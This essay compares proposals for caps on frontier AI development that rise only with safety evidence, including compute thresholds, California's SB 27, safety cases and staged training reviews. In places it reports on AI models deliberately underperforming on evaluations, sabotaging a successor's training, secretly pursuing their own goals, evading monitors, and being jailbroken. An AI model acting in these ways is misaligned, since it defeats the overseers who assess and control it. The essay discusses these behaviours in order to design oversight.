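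Lifland objects for a different reason: he thinks safety evidence is currently the wrong basis for a limit. His colleagues would rather restrict how companies divide up their computing power. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose a 15 percent cap, with the rest of the compute going to purposes such as serving customers and safety research. Independent auditors would verify how each company uses its compute. Larsen and Dean estimate that such a cap, starting in January 2027, would delay an intelligence explosion by about a year. They think that is too little to prevent disaster, and want governments to use the year to put Plan A or Plan S in place.

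This position is surprising because earlier in 2026 the same group, the AI Futures Project, had described a limit based on safety evidence as its best guess at the ideal. Its *How to pace the US frontier* described independent assessors who would estimate how much existential risk each company creates, and a law that would keep each company's figure below, for example, 1 percent a month. The group derived that number by assuming that an unrestrained race would carry a 75 percent chance of an AI takeover, and that regulation could reduce this to about 40 percent while keeping the United States ahead of China. Three companies each running a 1 percent monthly risk would reach a combined 40 percent in about 17 months. For comparison, US aviation rules allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour.

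A risk limit of this kind has advantages over a fixed share of compute. It lets companies go faster when they have a strong case that doing so is safe, and it rewards them for choosing safer methods that cost more. If a company catches its model trying to sabotage the training of its successor, the law gives the company a reason to withdraw the model, whereas a compute limit would only delay the successor. But a risk limit needs assessors who can accurately estimate unprecedented risks and resist companies that want lower estimates. It also gives a government a way to punish a company it dislikes. Auditors can check a compute budget without judging alignment, and the budget can apply to everyone equally.

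These are good reasons not to rely on risk estimates alone. They are weaker objections to a soft cap, which keeps a crude limit in force whenever the estimates are missing or unconvincing. A soft cap fails in the same way as a risk limit only if companies can pressure the assessors into giving approval.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) asks whether the industry should have any part in policing itself. He agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives are driving a race to the bottom, but points out that Anthropic was winning that race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei proposed to slow it. He also notes that Sam Altman and Elon Musk both responded favourably to the first essay. Altman and other OpenAI leaders then called for limits of their own in November. Agreement among the leading companies makes a cap easier to pass, but it is also a reason to scrutinize who gets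 to raise it. The second essay handles this better than the first because it would give the decision to a government.

### The five plans compared

Aguirre's plan and *Rolling Thresholds* would both hold back the next size of model when evidence of safety is lacking, although Aguirre's would do so reliably only under a treaty that interpreted his condition strictly. The other three proposals contain parts of a soft cap.

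| Plan | Default limit | What lifts it | Who verifies | Who decides | Soft cap? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aguirre, Keep the Future Human | 10²⁷ FLOP to train, 10²⁰ FLOP per second to run | A finding that it is safe, perhaps with provable guarantees | International agency | The agency with member states | Yes, once a treaty exists |
| *Rolling Thresholds for AGI Scaling Regulation* | A maximum size, reset each January | At least one model of the current size passes | Regulator, with challenges from rivals | The same regulator | Yes |
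| Conditional treaty, Scholefield and colleagues | None; oversight above a compute threshold | Not applicable; a finding of danger pauses development | AI Safety Institutes | Institutes, with states enforcing | No, unless institutes insist on safety cases |
| Plan A, AI Futures Project | A pause on training, then a limit on speed | A transparency regime; for superintelligence, certainty about alignment | Governments and outside researchers, using published research | The US, China and the Consortium | Only at the last step |
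| Second essay, Amodei | Capability thresholds | Matching gains in safety and security | Licensed testers and embedded evaluators | Government agency | The thresholds are; the waiting period is not |

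## What the cap should measure

Aguirre's plan and *Rolling Thresholds* both limit training compute, which is still the best single quantity to use for a limit that must apply before a model exists. But developers now have several ways to make a model more capable without adding to the total they report, so a cap on training compute has to count more than the final run, and it has to fall as methods improve. The other candidates make worse caps, although some of them limit things that training compute misses, such as how fast a company can do AI research.

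### Parameter count

The simplest candidate is the number of parameters, which *Cap Model Size for AI Safety* proposes limiting to a couple of hundred billion. A developer fixes this number when it designs the network, and anyone with access to the weights can count them. The number roughly tracks how much a model can store and how much it costs to run.

A parameter cap fails because a developer can keep the model the same size and train it on more data. By the rule of thumb for training FLOP, a model with 200 billion parameters needs 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train on 10 trillion tokens and 1.2 × 10²⁶ to train on 100 trillion. The second version should be considerably more capable, but any parameter cap that allows the first also allows the second.

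Small models can also be strong. According to *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), OpenAI's o1-mini could outperform many frontier models at coding and mathematics when it came out in 2024, though it was far smaller than the full o1 model. A parameter cap might even backfire, because it would push developers towards small, heavily trained models. These need less compute to run, so the same chips could run more copies.

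### The argument for training compute

The case for capping training compute has four premises:

1. Training compute predicts how capable a model will be.
2. Capability predicts how dangerous the model could be.
3. The developer knows the total before training starts.
4. Somebody else can measure it.

If all four conditions hold, even approximately, a limit on compute will stop dangerous models before anyone has built them. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that laws routinely rely on proxies, but they think compute is a poor one and getting worse.

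Their main target is the first premise, and efficiency gains are the plainest reason to doubt it. Suppose a regulator sets a cap of 10²⁷ FLOP, and suppose that algorithms improve so fast that the compute needed for a given ability falls to a third each year. After two years, developers can do with

10²⁷ ÷ 3² ≈ 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP

what took 10²⁷ at the start. The cap would have to fall to about 1.1 × 10²⁶ to have the same effect. If the regulator left it at 10²⁷, developers could build what would have taken 9 × 10²⁷ FLOP in the first year.

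The tripling is an assumption, and the answer depends heavily on it:

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Equivalent cap after 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 5 × 10²⁶ | 2.5 × 10²⁶ | 1.3 × 10²⁶ |
| 3 times | 3.3 × 10²⁶ | 1.1 × 10²⁶ | 3.7 × 10²⁵ |
| 10 times | 10²⁶ | 10²⁵ | 10²⁴ |

A regulator who assumed a doubling when the true rate was a tripling would be too lenient by a factor of more than three by the third year. With a tripling, the cap would forbid the 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP model from the earlier example by that year. A soft cap can also loosen while its number goes down. If safety evidence justified doubling the permitted scale after two years of tripling, the new limit would be 2.2 × 10²⁶, well below the original 10²⁷.

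Judging by recent models, a regulator would soon have to revise the number. Ball and Ramakrishnan note that o3-mini, another small OpenAI model, matched the full-size o1 in mathematics and coding only a few months after o1 appeared. In *Analyzing SB 27*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) judge that a newly trained model below 10²⁵ FLOP can probably already beat larger models that are several months old. The first is a single comparison and the second an expert judgement, so neither gives a yearly rate that a regulator could put into the formula.

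Developers can also save compute by starting from a model they already have. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, estimate how much several such techniques save:

- Distillation trains a small "student" model on the outputs of a larger "teacher". This and similar ways of reusing a model can save up to about ten times the compute.
- Model expansion enlarges a trained network and goes on training it, which saves 20 to 76 percent. At the top of that range, a run of 2.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP does the work of one of 10²⁷.
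- Fine-tuning, or further training on specially prepared data, raises a language model's performance by about 2 percent once it uses around 14 percent of the original training compute.

They caution that the estimates come from experiments not designed to measure savings. They recommend that American rules start counting fine-tuning once it exceeds 15 percent of the original compute. That may be a sensible way to spare small firms paperwork, but in a cap it would encourage developers to stop at 14 percent, and counting all fine-tuning seems simpler.

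Reinforcement learning also weakens the link between training compute and capability. When governments first wrote compute thresholds, the standard view was that pre-training took roughly 99 percent of a model's training compute. Ball and Ramakrishnan report that by mid-2025 observers put the later stages at 10 to 20 percent and expected the share to grow. A regulator can easily add those FLOP to the total, but a FLOP used for reinforcement learning may improve a model's reasoning much more than one used for pre-training, so two models with the same total can have very different capabilities.

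A developer can also improve a model's results without changing the model, by letting it use more computation per question. Models such as o1 do better on many tasks this way. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times more compute than the usual efficient amount at run time can make up for about 100 times less training compute. In mathematics and coding, using 100,000 to a million times more can make up for 1,000 to 10,000 times less training compute.

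This is expensive, which matters more for some uses than for others. The 500-billion-parameter network described earlier needs about 10¹⁵ FLOP to write a 1,000-token answer, which takes one of the earlier chips 2.5 seconds. Thinking a thousand times longer takes the same chip about 42 minutes. No company could afford that for every question to a popular chatbot, but somebody looking for one serious flaw in a bank's software easily could.

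A cap still has an effect when developers use these techniques, because a developer allowed ten times more compute can apply them to the larger budget and will usually end up with a better model than a rival who isn't allowed the extra compute. The first premise therefore holds when comparing models built with the same methods at about the same time, but 10²⁷ FLOP does not correspond to a particular level of ability.

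The second premise, that capability predicts danger, is even weaker. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. Ball and Ramakrishnan note that no research had shown models above that threshold to be especially likely to cause a catastrophe, and that most supporters defended the threshold as a rough way to pick out the generation after GPT-4. They also describe dangers that no single model's capability would reveal. A company might own a skilful autonomous agent that contains no secret information about biological weapons, and a much weaker model that contains some. Each could be tolerable alone, but the two could be dangerous in combination. Hundreds of small models working together might also be as dangerous as one large model.

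A supporter of soft caps can accept all of this. Most of the plans are motivated by the fear that a general system will become too capable for people to control, and high capability is close to a necessary condition for that danger. A cap doesn't have to cover a small model that helps with one kind of weapon, as long as another rule does.

The third premise is better supported, because developers still plan the compute for a large training run in advance. It would weaken if models came to learn continuously while in use, because training would then have no definite end and a model could pass the cap while serving customers.

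Compute is hard to measure partly because it is hard to inspect, but also because an inspector needs to know what to count. Ball and Ramakrishnan list several questions a law would have to answer. Does the total include the compute another model used to write the training data? If a run fails and restarts from a saved copy, do the wasted FLOP count? Does compute spent trying a new technique count if the technique achieves nothing? If an AI system discovers a more efficient design, does the total for a model built to that design include the discovering system's compute? They accept that all these questions have answers, but worry that different states will choose different ones and that developers will pick whichever method keeps them just under the threshold.

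### Counting everything behind an output

In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre answers most of these questions with an accounting rule based on what he calls a compute causal graph. For any output of an AI system, the graph contains all earlier computations whose results could have changed that output, including running the model, training it and preparing its data. If another AI model produced some of the data, the graph also includes the computations behind that model, and so on back. The tracing stops where a human made a significant change to the input. When it is unclear whether an earlier computation had any influence, Aguirre's rule is to assume that it did.

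A model's training compute is then all the compute in the graph that led to the finished network. This equals the figure developers already report for a single network trained on text that people wrote, but it is much larger than the reported figure for a distilled model.

Take a teacher with 1.5 trillion parameters, trained on 100 trillion tokens. By the usual rule, that took 9 × 10²⁶ FLOP, just inside Aguirre's cap. The teacher writes 10 trillion tokens of text, at 2 FLOP per parameter per token, which takes another 3 × 10²⁵. The developer trains a student with 100 billion parameters on this text, using 6 × 10²⁴. The usual count for the student is 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, too low even for the EU's reporting threshold. Aguirre's count is

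9 × 10²⁶ + 3 × 10²⁵ + 6 × 10²⁴ ≈ 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP

The student is still legal. But suppose the developer then trains a second large network, also with 9 × 10²⁶ FLOP, partly on text that the student generated. The new model's total includes all the compute behind the student, so it is over 1.8 × 10²⁷ FLOP and the model breaks the cap, although no single run exceeded it. The rule is meant to stop developers from exceeding the cap in steps, using each legal model to make better data for the next.

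Pistillo and Villalobos would have a regulator allow for a compute saving of up to ten times and rate the student at no more than 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about a sixteenth of Aguirre's figure. Their adjustment is meant to estimate what the student can do, while Aguirre's total counts all the compute that went into it. Their figure is probably a better guide to how dangerous the student is today, but Aguirre's is harder to evade, which matters for a cap that must hold over several generations of models.

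The recursive rule also has problems. It doesn't count models that a developer discards on human judgement, so a company could train twenty versions just under the cap, have its staff pick the best, and report one twentieth of the compute it used. A company might also exploit the phrase "significant change" by paying people to make small edits to machine-written text, then arguing that the compute used to generate the text no longer counts.

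A strict reading would instead count too much compute. Much of the text on the internet now comes from chatbots, so a model trained on it would be charged with the compute used to train those chatbots. If AI agents wrote the training software, the compute used to train them would count too, because their code affected the resulting model. Every new model might soon be over the cap before its own training began. To avoid this, a regulator would have to count only large contributors, such as a teacher model that supplied more than a certain share of the training data, and then guard against attempts to get around that threshold.

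### Speed of running

Aguirre's second limit, 10²⁰ FLOP per second, applies to running a model after training. He calculates this rate by dividing the compute used to produce an output by the time since the previous one. For a network running steadily, the rate is roughly the speed of the chip cluster it runs on, so it is fairly easy to meter. The remote permission system in his plan would cover clusters capable of 10¹⁸ FLOP per second, or about 2,500 of the earlier chips, so metering would start at a hundredth of the limit.

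Speed reflects how much work a system can do in a day, so a cap on speed addresses the danger from large teams of small models better than a cap on training compute does. It does much less to limit long thinking on a single problem. At Aguirre's limit, a system could still produce a hundred of those 42-minute answers every second. And because the limit applies to a rate, a slower system can do the same work if its owner waits.

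It is also unclear what counts as one system. Ten clusters that each run at half the limit are legal if they work separately, but Aguirre's definition suggests that they should count as one system if they exchange results all day. A meter on the chips would show ten legal clusters in either case, so someone would also have to know what data the clusters were exchanging.

### The share of compute that goes to research

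A different approach limits how much of its computing power a company may use to improve AI, rather than limiting individual models. In August 2026, the AI Futures Project set out four options for the United States, which it suggested trying roughly in order of difficulty. The last is the limit on estimated risk described earlier. The others restrict how companies use their chips or which models they may use.

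The simplest option is a temporary pause, during which companies must use all their compute to serve outside customers with existing models. The second would replace the pause with minimum shares of compute, for example 70 percent for outside customers and 25 percent for safety research, leaving at most 5 percent for making AI more capable. The third, which the group sees as an alternative to the second, would bar companies from using a model to help with AI research until nine months after it finished training.

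Regulators would struggle to tell safety research from other research, because most projects mix the two. The AI Futures Project proposes making companies publish the results of their safety work and nearly all of its code. A company could still use the compute reserved for safety to make its models more capable, but it would pay for all of the work and its competitors would benefit. But companies might keep their best methods out of the safety work to avoid revealing them, which would make the research less relevant to real systems. The group would therefore start by reserving about 5 percent of compute and increase the share once the rules worked. It assumes that some useful methods from the safety work would still improve capabilities, as if about another 5 percent of compute had gone to capabilities research.

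A company could also game the customer share by having a friendly customer generate training data with its model and sell the data back. The proposal would therefore forbid companies from buying AI-generated data or training on their customers' data.

A limit on the share of a company's compute tracks the pace of research and suits a government that is worried about AI systems improving their successors. But it is a poor ceiling because it sets no maximum model size. A company with a million of the earlier chips could complete a run of 10²⁷ FLOP in about 19 months using 5 percent of them. The compute allowed under a fixed share also grows with the company. If a company's total compute doubles every year, 5 percent of it after three years equals 40 percent of the starting total.

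The AI Futures Project points out another weakness. A constant share provides most of its extra time while AI is still relatively weak, when that time is less valuable. An age limit on research models has more of its effect later, when AI systems do most of the research. The group treats all these quantities as imperfect stand-ins for risk.

### California's SB 27

On 7 December 2026, State Senator Josh Becker introduced SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act. The bill is based on two of these ideas, a cap on research compute and a delay before companies use new models for research. California's attorney general is one of its sponsors. Lifland and colleagues, whose group advised another sponsor, set out how the bill would work from 1 April 2027.

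The bill applies to a "very large frontier developer", meaning a company that has spent more than $1 billion on frontier AI research over the past 12 months, including staff pay, and has trained at least one model with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. It would cap the percentage of compute such a company could use for frontier research, which covers training, experiments and running AI agents. The bill leaves the percentage blank for now.

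It also sets a deployment lag, again of unspecified length, which starts when the developer last changes a model's weights. During the lag, the developer may keep training and testing the model, sell access to it and use it for safety and security. The developer may not use the model to automate frontier research, or use the model's output to significantly improve its own designs or training methods.

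Lifland and colleagues want the bill to pass and think that, quite optimistically, it might gain a year. Their main objection is that both limits cover only models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. A company could do its research with smaller models, and if those are better than the older large models that the lag would allow, the lag will slow it down very little. The distilled student in the earlier example used 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP in its own training, so unless the law also counts the teacher's compute, the company could use it for research the day it was finished. Lifland and colleagues recommend removing or revising the exemption for smaller models.

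The $1 billion test has a similar gap. It counts only spending on models above 10²⁵ FLOP, so a company that moved its research to smaller models might escape the compute cap altogether. The bill also measures compute in operations and lets each developer choose the method of measurement. A company with several kinds of chip could choose a method, and assign its chips, to make its research share look as small as possible. Independent checks of the figures would not begin until October 2028, 18 months after the cap begins.

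Another worry is that the limits may start too late. Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast for an AI system that outperforms human AI researchers is May 2027, a month after the limits would start, and his colleagues' forecasts are for later that year. He and his colleagues also fear that the final limits will be too mild.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *RTFB*, endorses the bill but writes that a year earlier he would not have, for fear of clumsy or overzealous enforcement. He reports that Roon, a pseudonymous AI commentator, likes some of the bill's provisions but worries about capping a fraction of compute.

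Whether SB 27 is a soft cap depends on what would relax its limits. California's Office of Emergency Services would review and adjust both limits every quarter, according to Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026). From July 2027, the office could also slow AI progress in other ways or require a minimum share of compute for safety. Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act* adds that the state would have to make regulatory findings and consider less burdensome options before taking any such step.

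The state needs those findings in order to act, but they are not a standard that a developer can meet to earn a higher limit. Unless lawmakers tie an increase to evidence of safety, SB 27 is better described as a discretionary cap, even if the office considers such evidence in its quarterly review. The lag, like Amodei's waiting period, ends on schedule regardless of what anyone has found.

### Measured capability

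Compute is only a stand-in for capability, so a regulator might prefer to limit capability directly. The AI Futures Project suggests measuring it with something like the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score, and giving extra weight to risky abilities such as automating AI research. Such a score captures gains from efficiency, distillation and longer thinking, provided the testers let the model use them.

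Companies could try to lower the score, for instance by training a model to underperform on tests of AI research. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could usually catch this. Auditors could train the model further on the same tasks to see whether hidden ability appears, and have AI systems search the company's records for signs of deliberate underperformance. Keeping some tests private would also help.

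Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that rules that apply only once a model shows a dangerous property would give developers a reason not to look for it. The public relies on developers for much of what it knows about these systems. Such properties are also likely to emerge during training, when they are hardest to measure. Amodei's capability thresholds have the same timing problem.

One way round it is to state the limit in compute but set the number by capability. A May 2024 draft of SB 1047, which Pistillo and Villalobos quote, did something like this by covering any model trained with enough compute that one could reasonably expect it to perform at least as well as a 10²⁶ FLOP model from 2024. If efficiency tripled every year, the threshold would have fallen to about 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP by 2026 without new legislation. The final version of the bill dropped the clause.

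The draft left each developer to work out the limit, and two honest developers could have reached different answers. A regulator could set one limit for everyone. It could test recent models, estimate how much less compute they needed than older models with the same scores, and publish a new FLOP limit every few months. Developers would still know before a run whether it was legal. The limit would always lag slightly behind the newest methods, so a cautious regulator would set it somewhat lower than its estimate suggests.

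### Regulating companies instead of models

Ball and Ramakrishnan would avoid most of these measurements by applying frontier AI rules to companies that meet some test of size. The rules would cover everything those companies do. Their sample wording covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one.

Some people who favor regulating AI companies, rather than individual models, compare the companies to banks. American regulators approve drugs one at a time, because developing a drug takes years and a pill does not usually become more dangerous after it leaves the factory. A financial product can become risky overnight because of a failure elsewhere in the bank, which is why much financial regulation applies to the institution. AI models change quickly, and their safety depends on the company's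 monitoring, its security and the other systems it runs. A company that lets a spy steal an important algorithm, or that quietly abolishes an internal safety committee, has created a risk that no test of its models would find.

Legislators can follow which companies lead the field more easily than they can follow training methods, so the test would also need less frequent revision. A high spending threshold exempts startups, while a FLOP limit that falls every year will eventually cover small companies and universities, especially as chips get cheaper.

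California is moving towards a mixture of model and company tests. SB 53, its current law on frontier models, took effect on 1 January 2026 and combines a model threshold of 10²⁶ operations with a test of company revenue, according to the National Law Review's *California's SB 53* (2026). Mowshowitz says AB 1, a companion to SB 27, would lower the model threshold to 10²⁵. SB 27 uses a spending test much like the one Ball and Ramakrishnan drafted, and the objection to SB 27's exemption is one reason to go further in their direction. If the lag applied to every model a covered company uses for research, whatever its size, the company would gain nothing by switching to smaller ones.

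But a spending test only determines who must obey the rules, not how large a model they may train, and Ball and Ramakrishnan take no position on what the rules should require. A soft cap still needs a quantity to limit, so the company approach can supplement a FLOP cap but cannot replace it.

It also leaves out developers who follow close behind the leaders. If the cost of a given capability falls to a third each year, a firm can spend $300 million to reproduce what cost a leader $2.7 billion two years earlier, and never reach the billion-dollar threshold. Large companies might use such firms deliberately. Lifland and colleagues warn that under SB 27 a startup could do AI research with a frontier developer's newest model, with no lag and without using up any of the developer's research share, and the developer might then get the results. A ceiling on training compute would apply to any model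 that either company trained with those results, though it would not stop the startup's research.

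## What must be shown before the cap rises

Proposals for a soft cap on training compute differ widely in how much evidence they require before the cap rises. The least demanding condition is evidence that a model cannot do certain dangerous things, and the most demanding is a mathematical proof that it is safe. The leading models are already too capable to meet the first, at least in cybersecurity, and nobody knows how to meet the second. A regulator who wants a cap that can rise therefore has to use a condition between these two. Most of the evidence for meeting such conditions comes from tests that the newest models often recognise as tests.

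### Inability and safeguards

The easiest condition to check is that a model lacks dangerous abilities. Evaluators set it tasks that stand in for real harm, such as breaking into a simulated company network, and give it tools, extra training and many attempts. If it still fails, it probably couldn't cause the real harm either. Developers of small models can meet this condition today, but OpenAI has rated its frontier model Astra as Critical for cybersecurity, so the company could hardly use this argument to get permission for a larger model. The condition is useful only for the first few increases, because abilities that appear in one generation of models rarely disappear in the next.

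A failed test is also weak evidence that a model lacks an ability unless the model performed as well as it could. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal to license frontier models much as the United States licenses aircraft designs, describes "password-locked" models, which imitate a weaker model unless the prompt contains a password. A model that hid its abilities on its own would produce the same results without the company knowing.

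A somewhat stronger condition allows a model to have dangerous abilities as long as adequate safeguards prevent their use. To guard against human misuse, developers filter inputs and outputs, watch for suspicious accounts, and train models to refuse harmful requests. These defences have improved. According to a UK government announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, testers at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) once needed minutes to find a universal jailbreak, which is a general way round a model's safety rules. One model generation later, they needed several hours, roughly 40 times as long. But they could still get round the safeguards of every system they tested.

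The condition for raising the cap has to specify which attacker the safeguards must withstand and how much effort, because "adequate" can't mean unbreakable. A safeguard that takes an expert several hours to break would stop a bored teenager but not a criminal gang.

AI companies have made few commitments that a verifier could hold them to. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the written safety policies of twelve companies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18 percent, and the highest, Anthropic's, was 34 percent. The policies were especially weak on safeguards against losing control of a model, where companies typically described research directions instead of measures. Companies also tended to promise future safeguards without specifying them. The study did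 not assess what companies did in practice, and Anthropic has since rewritten its policy.

### Safety cases

A safety case ties this kind of evidence together. It starts from one main claim, for instance that a planned model will not cause a catastrophe while employees use it inside the company. The developer breaks this down into smaller claims until each rests on evidence that a verifier can examine. As Stelling and colleagues explain, safety cases for frontier AI typically rely on arguments of three kinds:

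- **Inability:** the model could not cause the harm if it tried.
- **Control:** the model might be able to, but safeguards would stop it.
- **Alignment:** the model is unlikely to try.

With each generation, it gets harder to argue that a model is unable to cause harm. The argument that safeguards would prevent harm also weakens as models get better at finding flaws in them. For a sufficiently capable model, the safety case would have to rest mainly on alignment, where the evidence is weakest. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues write in the UK AISI report *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026) that alignment is "not solved" and that developers cannot yet guarantee that their systems will always behave as intended.

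A safety case can be unconvincing even when each of its claims is convincing. *Certified Safe* describes a suggestion that regulators and developers assign each claim a probability, such as 99.7 percent, and combine the probabilities. If ten independent claims must all be true, the case holds with probability 0.997¹⁰, or about 97 percent. With a hundred such claims, the figure is about 74 percent.

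Three backup safeguards that each fail one time in ten will all fail together only one time in a thousand, if their failures are independent. But a model that has learned how its developer monitors it might get past all three at once, so the developer needs evidence that the failures are independent as well as that each safeguard works.

The list of claims may also be incomplete. US aviation regulators have built up thousands of rules over decades of experience, such as the requirement that a flight attendant be able to enter the cockpit if the pilots become incapacitated. Frontier AI has no comparable record, and *Certified Safe* treats the difficulty of writing a complete list as perhaps the greatest threat to its scheme. It warns of the "Lucretius problem", the mistake of assuming that no future harm will be much worse than past ones. Most of the companies that Stelling and colleagues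 assessed scored near zero on commitments to look for previously unknown risks.

A developer could submit a safety case for a frontier model tomorrow, but its argument about loss of control probably would not withstand scrutiny from a verifier determined to find flaws.

### Risk bounds and proof

A numerical risk bound sets how strong the case must be. The AI Futures Project gives the example of requiring a company to keep the existential risk it creates below 1 percent a month. At exactly 1 percent a month, the risk over a year would be about 11 percent.

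The regulator would take a weighted average of several assessors' estimates. These must cover a future period, because a failure could be irreversible. The assessors would also have to agree on what counts as an AI takeover, since one might happen in many small steps. The AI Futures Project contrasts a late marker, such as a billion deaths, with an early one, such as a chief executive no longer being able to switch off the company's data centre. It prefers early markers because governments could still act at that point, but finds them rather vague.

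The average could hide a large disagreement. If two assessors put the monthly risk at 0.2 percent and a third puts it at 2 percent, the unweighted average is 0.8 percent and the company passes, although one assessor puts the risk at twice the limit. A soft cap places the burden of proof on the developer, so it would be more consistent to require every estimate to fall below the limit, or at least to require the developer to respond to the highest one.

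Nobody can reliably meet a numerical bound at present. US rules for commercial space launches limit the expected number of casualties to 0.0001, which engineers can calculate from hazards such as falling debris, toxic gas and blast. *Certified Safe* finds no reliable way to calculate most AI risks, because there is too little experience of the harms and the models change too fast. Companies also have not said how much risk they would tolerate. All twelve in the study by Stelling and colleagues scored below 25 percent on defining an acceptable level of risk, and they often used words like "severe" without giving them a measurable meaning.

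One alternative is to require developers to make the risk as low as reasonably practicable and clearly below some unacceptable level. This avoids the need for a precise figure, but somebody still has to judge whether the risk is below that level.

A formal proof, the standard Aguirre suggests, would be stronger than any estimate because it would show that a system meets a stated specification for every possible input. But nobody has expressed "this model will not help to cause a catastrophe" in mathematical form, and whether it is true depends on people and computers far outside the network. The obstacle is now the lack of a theorem to prove, rather than a shortage of skill at writing proofs. Hobbhahn (2026), in *On Testifying on Misaligned AI in the U.S. Senate*, mentions that an unreleased OpenAI model has produced a machine-verified resolution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question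 about the equations of fluid flow.

Proof can still help with the parts of a system that engineers can specify exactly, such as the software that limits which computers a model can reach. A developer could use such a proof in a control argument.

### Security

Because a thief could remove a stolen model's safeguards, security needs a condition of its own. The usual scale comes from *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Nevo and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation. It has five levels, according to the attackers that a developer could probably stop:

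1. Amateurs.
2. Professional hackers making a moderate effort or looking for easy targets.
3. Criminal syndicates and insiders, such as a bribed employee.
4. Standard operations by the most capable hacking organisations, chiefly those of leading states.
5. The top-priority operations of the very best of those organisations.

In August 2026, the AI Futures Project wrote that US companies were "far from having security that is robust to nation state actors". By that account, they were below level 5 and very probably below level 4. This is an outside group's judgement, but a regulator would need the results of an inspection before raising a cap.

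The level of security required should depend on what a thief could do with the model. *Certified Safe* suggests that a regulator could certify data centres up to a particular security level, and that a developer could train a model only in a centre secure enough for the abilities it expected the model to have. Similar requirements would apply anywhere else the developer stores the model, and to the login details of employees with access to it. These protections have to be in place before training begins, because a partly trained model may already be worth stealing.

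Researchers have reconstructed part of the weights of several commercial models just by sending queries through the public interface, so thieves don't always need to break in. The threat from insiders has also changed, now that AI agents do much of the work inside AI companies. Hobbhahn, who runs the AI deception research group Apollo Research, describes a model that secretly pursues its own goals as a new kind of insider threat. A company might therefore be well defended against bribed employees and still fall short at level 3.

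If a soft cap required security level 5 today, it would not rise, however safe the next model was. This may hurt the United States less than it seems, because racing ahead when security is weak gives rivals better models to steal. The AI Futures Project thinks that slowing down while rushing to improve security might even leave the country with a larger lead over China.

### Evidence about a model that does not exist yet

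Safety cases and risk bounds are both hard to use for raising a cap, because the verifier can examine only existing models and the decision concerns a larger one that nobody has trained. In the earlier example, a developer has trained a model with 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP and wants to train a successor with 2.4 × 10²⁶, above the cap of 10²⁶. Even a perfect safety case for the first model would not be direct evidence about the second. Training and testing the second model would give better evidence, but the cap exists to stop developers from doing that.

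*Certified Safe* proposes making the decision in stages throughout the training run. A developer that planned to use more than 10²⁶ FLOP would first apply for permission to train, describing the model's design, its data and the timetable for using the compute. Most importantly, the developer would use scaling laws and its experience with earlier models to predict how the new model will score on various tests at each of many checkpoints, which are copies saved partway through training. Each prediction would include a tolerance range. A board of independent experts and officials would examine the reasoning behind the predictions, and would be unlikely to grant permission if it could not verify that reasoning.

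The forecasts also determine the precautions, which must include a safety buffer so that they still work if the model turns out somewhat more capable than expected. The developer has a reason to forecast accurately, because an overestimate means paying for unnecessary precautions and an underestimate may cause delays during training.

Suppose the developer predicts that a third of the way through the run, at 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the model will solve 40 percent of a set of hacking tasks, give or take 5 percentage points. If the model solves 42 percent, training continues. If it solves 55 percent, the developer must revise its later forecasts, and if the new ones are much higher, it must strengthen its safety and security measures. The board can halt the run if the model already matches the best in the world and is still improving quickly, or if the board would probably have refused permission had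 it seen the new forecasts at the start. Tests that need few resources run very frequently, and the full set runs at longer intervals, to catch abilities that appear suddenly.

This makes the problem much smaller. The new run passes the old model's 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP after using a quarter of its own compute. From then on, the board extrapolates from each checkpoint to the next, rather than from the old model to one trained with four times the compute.

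Forecasts of a model's abilities are the weak point. Researchers can predict a model's loss from its compute and then estimate test scores from the loss, but *Certified Safe* concedes that this may miss abilities that emerge suddenly. New techniques can also quickly make existing forecasts obsolete, as happened with chain of thought, in which a model writes out its reasoning before it answers.

Developers now use more reinforcement learning than they did when *Certified Safe* appeared, so a checkpoint from the middle of pre-training may be a poor guide to the finished model. The scheme partly allows for this by requiring developers to fine-tune each checkpoint before testing, to bring out what it can do, but a short round of fine-tuning is not much like months of reinforcement learning.

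The tolerance ranges are also a weakness. *Certified Safe* would accept wide ranges for particularly novel models, which regulators understand least, and only a very surprising result would fall outside a wide range. The safety buffer has to be larger than the likely error in the forecasts, and nobody knows how large that error is at an untried scale.

Finally, the forecasts cover a model's capabilities, not how it will use them. Scaling laws don't predict whether a model will deceive its evaluators, so a run could match every forecast and still produce a model that nobody should use.

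### How much a clean record proves

Even for an existing model, a clean test record proves less than one might expect. Suppose that a model fails each test with probability p, independently of the others. The probability that it gets through n tests without a failure is

(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−pn)

By convention, statisticians rule out any failure rate that would make a clean record less than 5 percent likely. Setting e^(−pn) equal to 0.05 gives pn = ln 20, which is almost exactly 3. So after n clean tests, the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate is about

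3 ÷ n

A hundred tests without a failure show only that a model's failure rate is below about 3 percent. Showing that the rate is below one in a million takes about three million tests without a failure, or about 4.7 million if the model fails once.

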